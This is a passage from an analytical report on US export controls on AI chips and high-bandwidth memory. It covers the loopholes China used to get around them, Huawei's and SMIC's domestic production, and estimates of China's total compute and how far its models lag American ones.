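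The December 2024 rule controls a stack according to its bandwidth density, the amount of data it can move per second for each square millimetre of its area. The limit is 2 gigabytes a second. An HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives

819 ÷ 110 ≈ 7.4

and every kind of HBM in production at the time was over the limit. Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea, but they use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule covers it.

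BIS announced the rule on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply with the memory controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates. They put China's total stock of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, which was then struggling to sell HBM for Western accelerators. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million of them. US officials had been signalling the controls for nine months, which gave Chinese companies plenty of warning.

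The rule also did not cover HBM already attached to a processor. In late 2024 and early 2025, companies including Taiwan's CoAsia Electronics and Faraday reportedly supplied China with Samsung HBM loosely attached to very simple or non-working chips. Buyers could remove the stacks and use them. SemiAnalysis thinks these companies have stopped, because their revenues have returned to normal, but others may have taken up the trade.

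Memory attached to AI chips now also enters China legally. Each H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a licence for 75,000 H200s covers 450,000 stacks, all of a newer generation than CXMT can make. Chinese companies can't easily reuse the stacks in Huawei's chips, but they don't need to, because the H200 is better than those chips.

Other gaps concern the equipment for making HBM in China:

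- BIS did not put CXMT on the Entity List in December 2024, although it added 140 other companies. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China. CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.
- The controls don't cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins memory dies directly, without solder bumps. It makes stacks thinner and will probably be essential for future generations.
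- CXMT can send some of the work to Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu, so listing CXMT alone would not be enough.

Even with these gaps, the memory controls seem to be hurting China. Patel and colleagues report that during the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax these controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Beijing may have asked only for what it thought it could get, but the request fits Patel and colleagues' finding that memory was about to become the main limit on Huawei's output.

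### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC has needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a logic die made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then on the Entity List, had ordered the dies and presented the design as its own, so TSMC did not know they were for Huawei. The dies then went to Huawei, which had them packaged with memory. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

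Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way, and the House committee gives a similar number. The Ascend 910B uses one logic die and the 910C uses two. Based on estimates of Huawei's shipments by Patel's firm, all the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed little more than 2 million working dies. Huawei also used some dies from SMIC, but one intermediary could have supplied nearly all the dies it needed for those two years.

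TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion. It would presumably argue in its defence that a foundry has limited knowledge of the chips it makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that the file doesn't clearly show how fast the finished product will be. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product.

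### The foundry rule

In January 2025 BIS therefore stopped relying on what customers said about performance. Suppose a designer in Singapore orders a 7-nanometre logic chip from TSMC. TSMC now has to presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip, and needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world. Under the original rule, there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

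- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions to count as authorised.
- TSMC packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the same.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the limit is well below Nvidia's best chips. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Transistor counts are a cruder measure than performance, but they are much harder to lie about because the foundry knows which process it used and can work out the total with the packager.

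The House committee considered the exceptions a serious flaw. A Chinese designer could leave out HBM, stay just below the transistor limit and still get a chip that exceeded the US performance limits. In August 2026, a member of the House was still asking the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

The November 2026 rule removes the second and third options if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, in another country on BIS's lists of concern, or in one of the five countries the rule singled out for new licence requirements (National Law Review, 2026). The Singaporean designer therefore has to be approved or authorised, however small its chip is, while a designer in Germany with no such parent can still rely on a transistor count. A Chinese company could exploit this through a German front company if it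 hid the ownership from the foundry.

The change also affects companies that have done nothing wrong. Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers had used the simpler procedure to handle orders from designers in other countries quickly, and they now fear losing business, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026).

Some trade between TSMC and China remains legal and indirectly helps Huawei. Xiaomi and Oppo can have phone chips made at TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for accelerators. SemiAnalysis also believes Huawei has used shell companies to obtain server processors made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

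### Korean factories in China

Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory used for storage, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. These factories depend on American equipment, and for a time they could receive most of it without individual licences because BIS had made them "validated end-users". In 2023 BIS expanded this status so that, in practice, it had no end date.

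BIS withdrew the Korean companies' validated end-user status at the end of 2025. BIS's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) calls the status a loophole and argues that the companies should face the same rules as their competitors. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) projects that the change will bring in 1,000 more licence applications a year.

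BIS eventually gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026. It also gave one to TSMC, whose Nanjing factory had lost the same status. SK Hynix's licence limits quantities and excludes equipment for expanding capacity or upgrading technology, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

The ban on expansion has become a problem for Washington's own plans. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, is considering a $45 billion investment in two NAND plants in New York state. To help pay for them, SK Hynix wants to fill an empty cleanroom in Dalian with American machines. It argues that this isn't an expansion because the building already exists. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has rejected this argument, though BIS has not formally denied the licence. In November, the two sides were also still negotiating the 2027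 licence for maintaining the Dalian plant, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

Kessler's argument about the definition is reasonable, since new machines in an empty room would increase output. It's less clear that refusing the machines makes the United States safer. The Dalian plant makes storage chips, which are much less scarce in China than HBM, and if SK Hynix can't produce more there, China's own YMTC may get the orders. The case for refusal is that equipment in China is hard to monitor and Beijing could put pressure on a foreign owner in a crisis.

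Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is burdening companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Chinese state media have made the same argument to encourage South Korea to resist. Samsung and SK Hynix have begun testing Chinese equipment in case the US restrictions tighten, according to the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). The Chinese equipment costs 20 to 30% less than Western equipment. An order from either company would give a Chinese toolmaker valuable proof that its machines work.

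### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

American toolmakers have long objected that unilateral controls hand their Chinese business to foreign competitors and encourage China to build its own machines.

American toolmakers are right that they lose sales when allies don't adopt the same controls. Japanese toolmakers have made sales at good margins where Japan's rules are looser than America's, and many key suppliers get well over 40% of their revenue from China. But the losses for American companies can be modest. In October 2025 Applied Materials estimated that the rule on affiliates of Entity List companies, now suspended, would cost it about $600 million over the following financial year, roughly 2% of its revenue.

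The objection is weaker while demand exceeds supply. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its machine sales in 2026, yet its revenue in the third quarter was 55% higher than a year earlier. It plans to produce 30% more immersion and EUV machines in 2027 but still doesn't expect to meet demand that year or in 2028. Other customers would probably buy many of the immersion machines that a ban kept out of China. They might not want the older models, and losing a customer as large as China would hurt toolmakers more after the AI boom.

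Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already supply etching and deposition machines to some of China's more advanced production lines. The government has told chipmakers to use domestic equipment for half of new capacity, according to a Tom's Hardware story reposted by SoylentNews. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion. The controls have surely helped these companies find customers, although Beijing was supporting the industry before 2022. But the House committee found that Chinese suppliers lagged in most of the equipment needed for frontier chips.

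Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. China's best-known immersion machine, from the Shanghai company SMEE, had no confirmed use in production as of April 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that losing access to ASML's machines would give China "a lot more motivation" to build its own, but that it had "a very, very long way to go". Fouquet was speaking to investors, who like to hear that ASML has no serious competitor. But he did not warn that controls would quickly create one, although ASML has an interest in telling governments that they will.

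The controls seem to help the United States most where China has no substitute close to ready, as with EUV and immersion lithography. Chinese companies can already compete in etching and cleaning machines, so a ban on exporting those to China is more likely to give these companies customers than to stop a factory from opening.

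## What China can make itself

Chinese companies now make some version of every main part of an AI accelerator without TSMC or EUV machines. But their logic dies are years behind Nvidia's, and they can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory to go with them.

### Logic dies from SMIC and Hua Hong

SMIC makes Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, on a 7-nanometre-class process called N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). An immersion DUV machine can print lines about 43 nanometres wide in one exposure, but the finest wires on such a chip are about 20 nanometres wide. SMIC therefore prints part of a layer, etches it and prints the rest in the gaps. Another method is to coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film, remove the line and use the two remaining strips as a finer pattern.

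Each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of error. If the second pattern lands a few nanometres off, two wires may touch. If each pass ruined 0.5% of the dies, 82% would still be good after 40 passes, but only 61% after 100. A factory with EUV machines can print many of the same layers with one pass each.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. The same defect density would, by the simple yield formula, give 35% for one of the Ascend 950's dies, at 400 square millimetres, and 12% for a die of 800. The lower yields on larger dies help explain why phone processors were better business for SMIC, and why Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that it used relatively little of its capacity for Ascends.

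SMIC is trying to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, Tom's Hardware reports. It can pay for some of this itself, since its net profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, and doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond a 5-nanometre equivalent this decade.

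Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, is preparing to become the second Chinese company to make 7-nanometre chips. Its subsidiary Huali began researching the process in 2025 at a Shanghai factory, with help from Huawei and Chinese toolmakers including SiCarrier, according to CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* (2026). Huali aimed to reach a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, a Chinese chip designer that lost access to TSMC when Washington blacklisted it, is already using the line for prototypes, according to The News International's *AI chip race*. The line's yield is unknown, so it's hard to say how many working chips it will add.

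### CXMT's memory

*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) puts CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, three generations behind the leaders in the DRAM dies that go into HBM. In October 2026 CXMT was about to start limited production of HBM3E, the generation that Nvidia's H200 uses. Only 20 to 30% of its units were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* attributes these details to anonymous sources and also reports that Chinese buyers sometimes pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other chip designers have raised their prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs have risen.

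CXMT had little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Its gross margin on its main business was about 85% in the first half of 2026 because of the worldwide DRAM shortage, and every wafer it uses for HBM is one it can't sell as ordinary memory. The prospectus for its July stock market listing doesn't include an HBM project, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). But CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of the year, and the new DRAM factories it is building or planning could double its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month. XMC, a smaller company, has been building an HBM line since 2024 but hasn't confirmed any production.

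Packaging is less of a weakness. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to join wafers in its storage chips. Foreign companies can still sell China most packaging equipment. Besi is the leading maker of machines for hybrid bonding single dies, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI.

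### Two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei has designed its current chips around the memory shortage. Processing a chatbot user's prompt takes mostly arithmetic, while writing the answer takes fast memory, and Huawei sells one chip for each job. Both chips use the same logic dies, but the Ascend 950PR, for prompts, moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, while the 950DT, for answers and training, moves 4 terabytes.

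Huawei describes the memory in both chips as HBM of its own design and doesn't say who makes it. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. This would also explain how Huawei could mass-produce the 950PR early in 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM.

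The 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, but its memory is about as fast. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so the 950DT could be decent value for generating answers, if Huawei can make enough of them.

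The Substrate ranks Cambricon second among Chinese designers, followed by Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. T-Head and Kunlunxin have ready customers in their parent companies' cloud businesses, as Google's chip unit does. But all of these designers need Chinese wafers and memory, which are scarce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited output as a more immediate problem for China than chip design.

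### How much Huawei will produce in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia accelerators. It based the estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support.

To compare the two companies' computing power, it converts each chip into H100-equivalents. The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 does 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The older 910C doesn't support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' 16-bit speeds instead. That gives 0.76, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. Multiplying the units by these ratings gives:

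| Chip | Memory | Units | Rating | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR-type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | | **867,000** |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. About 42% of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year.

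The stockpile figure depends heavily on assumptions. Epoch AI starts with the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 controls and assumes that 80% went to Huawei. At 16 gigabytes each, Huawei's share comes to 166 million gigabytes. Chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including an allowance for packages that failed. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 350,000 910Cs, or 280,000 after further packaging losses. Epoch AI then adds 150,000, because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

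The smuggling figures are even less reliable. Epoch AI took the unusually high revenue of two Samsung memory distributors suspected of smuggling, assumed it came from selling HBM to China at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM may also be too high, since CXMT was only about to begin limited HBM3E production in October and Tom's Hardware reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Without those chips, Huawei's total would fall to about 750,000 H100-equivalents.

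The rating also favours the 910C. It is slower than the 950 on 8-bit work but scores higher because Epoch AI compares it with the H100's slower 16-bit speed. Using the H100's 8-bit speed for every chip would reduce Huawei's total to about 700,000.

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. Estimates of the number of chips have varied much more. For 2025, the US Commerce Department said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips, while Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both estimated about 800,000.

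### From a memory shortage to weak chips

Once the foreign memory is gone, Huawei's output will depend mainly on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI splits the resulting gap with Nvidia into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

For 2026, counting only Chinese HBM, this gives 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. For 2028 it gives 11 × 9, or about 100.

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT is starting from so little. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and its yield should improve with practice. Meanwhile, Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic with each gigabyte of memory. By 2028 Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, and weak chips would limit it about as much as scarce memory. If Huawei also smuggled in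 ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would still make only 11% of Nvidia's output.

The forecast for 2028 depends on the memory of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip, which could be anywhere from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. The choice of measure also affects the comparison. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

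Many chip designers want SMIC's capacity. A rough calculation suggests that it is tight, but less of a problem for Huawei than the supply of HBM. SMIC plans a fivefold increase to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies that it started with about 20,000. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire put China's output of smartphone chips at more than 50 million a year. If they were all the size of the Kirin 9020, making them at a 70% yield would take about 13,000 wafers a month. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 4,400, at a 35% yield and with a fifth of the packages failing. That leaves fewer than 3,000 for everyone else. Huawei can get more logic dies by making fewer phones, but that wouldn't give it more HBM.

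Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. In September it brought the first of these, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The N+4 process increases transistor density by only 20%, so to quadruple performance Huawei needs a further gain of about 3.3 times. Most of that will have to come from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which make failures more expensive.

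### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of logic on top of another. Even if SMIC can't make transistors smaller, Huawei can fit more of them into the same area by splitting a circuit between two dies and bonding them face to face. Some signals then travel a few thousandths of a millimetre up or down instead of along a long wire across the chip, which saves time and power. Huawei hopes to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process this way by 2031, although the transistors would still be 5-nanometre-class.

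Huawei is starting with phone processors. It reports that its 2026 Kirin has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous one. It also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that these gains come from different settings, so a user can't have both at once.

Large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. At the 70% yield in Epoch AI's example, about half of all pairs of phone dies would have two good dies, compared with fewer than 2% at the 12% yield of an 800-square-millimetre die. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, though that is slower than bonding whole wafers. Heat is also a problem because a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one or the package.

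Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process.

### Joining weak chips together

For now, Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's 910C chips optically, compared with 72 accelerators in an Nvidia rack. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, each 910C has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but Huawei uses five times as many, so the whole system is faster than Nvidia's.

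It also uses 559 kilowatts, against 145 for Nvidia's rack, and is about 2.3 times less efficient, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. This matters less in China than in the United States, because China has plenty of electricity.

The next system, the Atlas 950, can join 8,192 chips in about 160 cabinets and does 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). On paper, that equals about 4,000 H100s, or 22 of Nvidia's current Blackwell racks. The system is big enough to hold a very large model in its shared memory. It suits models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, because Huawei can spread the experts over thousands of chips so each chip has less to do.

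But Huawei can't give every pair of chips in such a large system a full-speed connection. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and messages between distant chips share links with other traffic. Programmers must place tasks that exchange a lot of data on nearby chips, or the chips will sit idle. Nvidia's customers have less of this to do, because all 72 chips in a rack can communicate at full speed.

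Huawei's Ascend chips are harder to use because CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. When the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, runs on Ascends, and Reuters reported that it was partly trained on them. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei didn't specify which stage of training. That matters because fine-tuning a finished model is far easier than training one from scratch. Software could improve faster than hardware, since Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to find and report CANN's faults.

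Better software and networks would get more computing out of each Ascend chip, but they wouldn't increase the number of chips Huawei has. McGuire said that US government analysts had assumed China could link chips with no loss of performance, and that even then, its shortage of chips left it far behind.

### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated its power from satellite images by counting and measuring the cooling units on each building, since nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat. They identified four finished buildings with enough cooling for AI and room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running.

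The part of Huawei's Horinger campus in operation by August 2026 used an estimated 170 megawatts and had computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The campus has cost about $6.4 billion so far. It has roughly 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The power estimate is fairly solid. The substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, about what four such buildings would need, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The chip estimate is much less certain because satellites can't photograph the chips. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled the racks with what it was selling about four months earlier, which gave 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents,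 and even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Chinese chips for the same electricity, so a Chinese site with as much power as an American one would have 40% of the computing capacity. China can make up for that by building more power stations, but it would also need more chips. Huawei expects to install Ascend 950s in the next building at Horinger. Epoch AI expects that building to open in early 2028 and to bring the site's computing capacity to the equivalent of 141,000 Nvidia H100s.

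### Money, mandates and lithography research

The Chinese government has financed the chip industry since 2014 by buying stakes in companies through a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund. The fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Local governments invest too. SwaySure, a memory company in Shenzhen, began with state-owned capital. Some of the larger companies now need this money less. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, about 38% of what the Big Fund raised in its third round.

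Beijing also creates demand for Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. Such rules do little to raise Huawei's output today, because it can already sell everything it makes. They matter more to smaller designers, and reassure foundries and memory makers that Chinese chips will still have buyers if Nvidia's become easy to get.

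Lithography is the hardest problem for China to solve by spending more. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype in Shenzhen. The machine could generate EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin mass production with its machines until about 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know the design can work, but they have to replace Zeiss's mirrors and many other parts that ASML could buy. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's advanced lithography machines to make a difference before 2030.

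### Can China be nearly self-sufficient and still far behind?

The Swiss bank UBS expects nearly 90% of China's AI processors to be made domestically by 2028. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Both forecasts could be right, because UBS's figure is a share of the processors China gets, while Epoch AI's compares a Chinese company's output with that of a company that sells to much of the world.

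Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market depends on how many chips China imports as well as how many it makes. Suppose Chinese factories produce a million H100-equivalents in 2028 and China imports another 110,000. Chinese chips then have 90% of the market, even if Nvidia makes 100 million that year and China's production is only 1% of Nvidia's. If Washington and Beijing let in three million H200s instead, the Chinese share falls to 25% with no change in Chinese production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

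A high share of the domestic market is poor evidence that Chinese chipmakers have caught up. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that the company's share of the Chinese accelerator market had fallen to zero. The main reason was that the US and Chinese governments restricted its sales.

Epoch AI's comparison is also incomplete. On the Chinese side, it covers only Huawei and assumes that other designers get 35% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If they used it as effectively as Huawei does, China's total from Chinese HBM would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of one million. Chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, could add more. On the US side, the comparison counts Nvidia's chips but not the accelerators of Google, Amazon and AMD.

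## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Besides chips made in China, Chinese AI developers use chips that Nvidia sold them legally, smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Together these give China about five times as much computing power as Huawei will produce in 2026, and Chinese models have stayed within about half a year of the best American ones.

### How much computing power China has

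In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100s. Chinese companies rented about 1 million of these abroad, according to ServerNews. Roughly 900,000 more, a fifth of the total, were smuggled, Hindustan Times reports. That leaves about 2.7 million for Chinese-made chips and legal imports together.

Early in 2026, ChinaTalk had reached a much lower figure, 2.8 million, by two different methods. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria added up the supply. Legal purchases came to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. They included 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 because the measure leaves out the fast memory that makes them good at running finished models. Zakaria put smuggled chips at about 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined, which leaves about 1.9 million for Chinese-made and rented chips.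 The 90% confidence range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Nick Corvino worked backwards from what the chips do, in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Corvino estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other AI services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. If chips in service are busy 55% of the time, that work needs about 431,000 of them, and training needs another 128,000. The total, about 558,000, is the smallest number of chips that could do all this. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, because many are in transit, being installed or in reserve:

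558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino chose 20% from a plausible range of 10 to 30%, and that range gives estimates from 1.9 to 5.6 million. The 558,000 figure also includes idle chips. If Corvino had applied the 20% only to the chips in use, about 270,000 on average, the estimate would have been about 1.4 million.

Customs and production data summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* show that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 physically ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

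| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | end of 2025 | about 2 million | left out |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | early 2026 | 2.8 million | included |
| ChinaTalk, from workloads | early 2026 | 2.8 million | included |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 4.6 million | included |

These estimates conflict less than they seem. Adding a million rented chips to Epoch AI's total gives about 3 million, close to ChinaTalk's. ChinaTalk's estimate could differ from the Institute for Progress's mostly because of their dates. Chinese officials put China's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. At that rate, 2.8 million would become 4.4 million in six months. ChinaTalk also left out orders for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X because they were unconfirmed.

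(An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. If the officials counted 16-bit operations, their figure equals about 2.6 million H100s. The Institute for Progress has about 3.6 million inside China, but an official count may well miss smuggled chips.)

Rented chips are the least certain part of any estimate of China's total computing power. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress expected rented computing power to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. It made that forecast before the November 2026 rule restricted renting.

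### Why the models are only about six months behind

The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

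The gap in model quality is much smaller. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese models with downloadable weights four to seven months behind in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. These comparisons use release dates, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap.

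Much of the puzzle disappears once computing power is converted into time. Each step up in a model's ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company's lead depends on how many times its computing power is double its rival's. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies roughly

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)

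A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, each worth 3.25 months of lead. If Chinese companies doubled their computing power while American companies added none, the expected American lead would shrink by only about three months. This estimate is based on past progress, so it could change if new training methods make better or worse use of extra chips.

A company with few chips can also put most of them into one model. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, compared chips to production lines in 2025 (Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*). A company with only a few lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make many. Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked among the world's best open models when it was released in 2025, but it drew complaints that it was very slow, which Moonshot acknowledged in a post on X, according to Mint's *China has top-flight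 AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. Publishing a model's weights partly eases the shortage, because customers can run the model on their own machines. But it makes the model harder to charge for, and China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

That still leaves about six months to explain, since 16 times the computing power should give a lead of 13 months.

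#### Efficient methods

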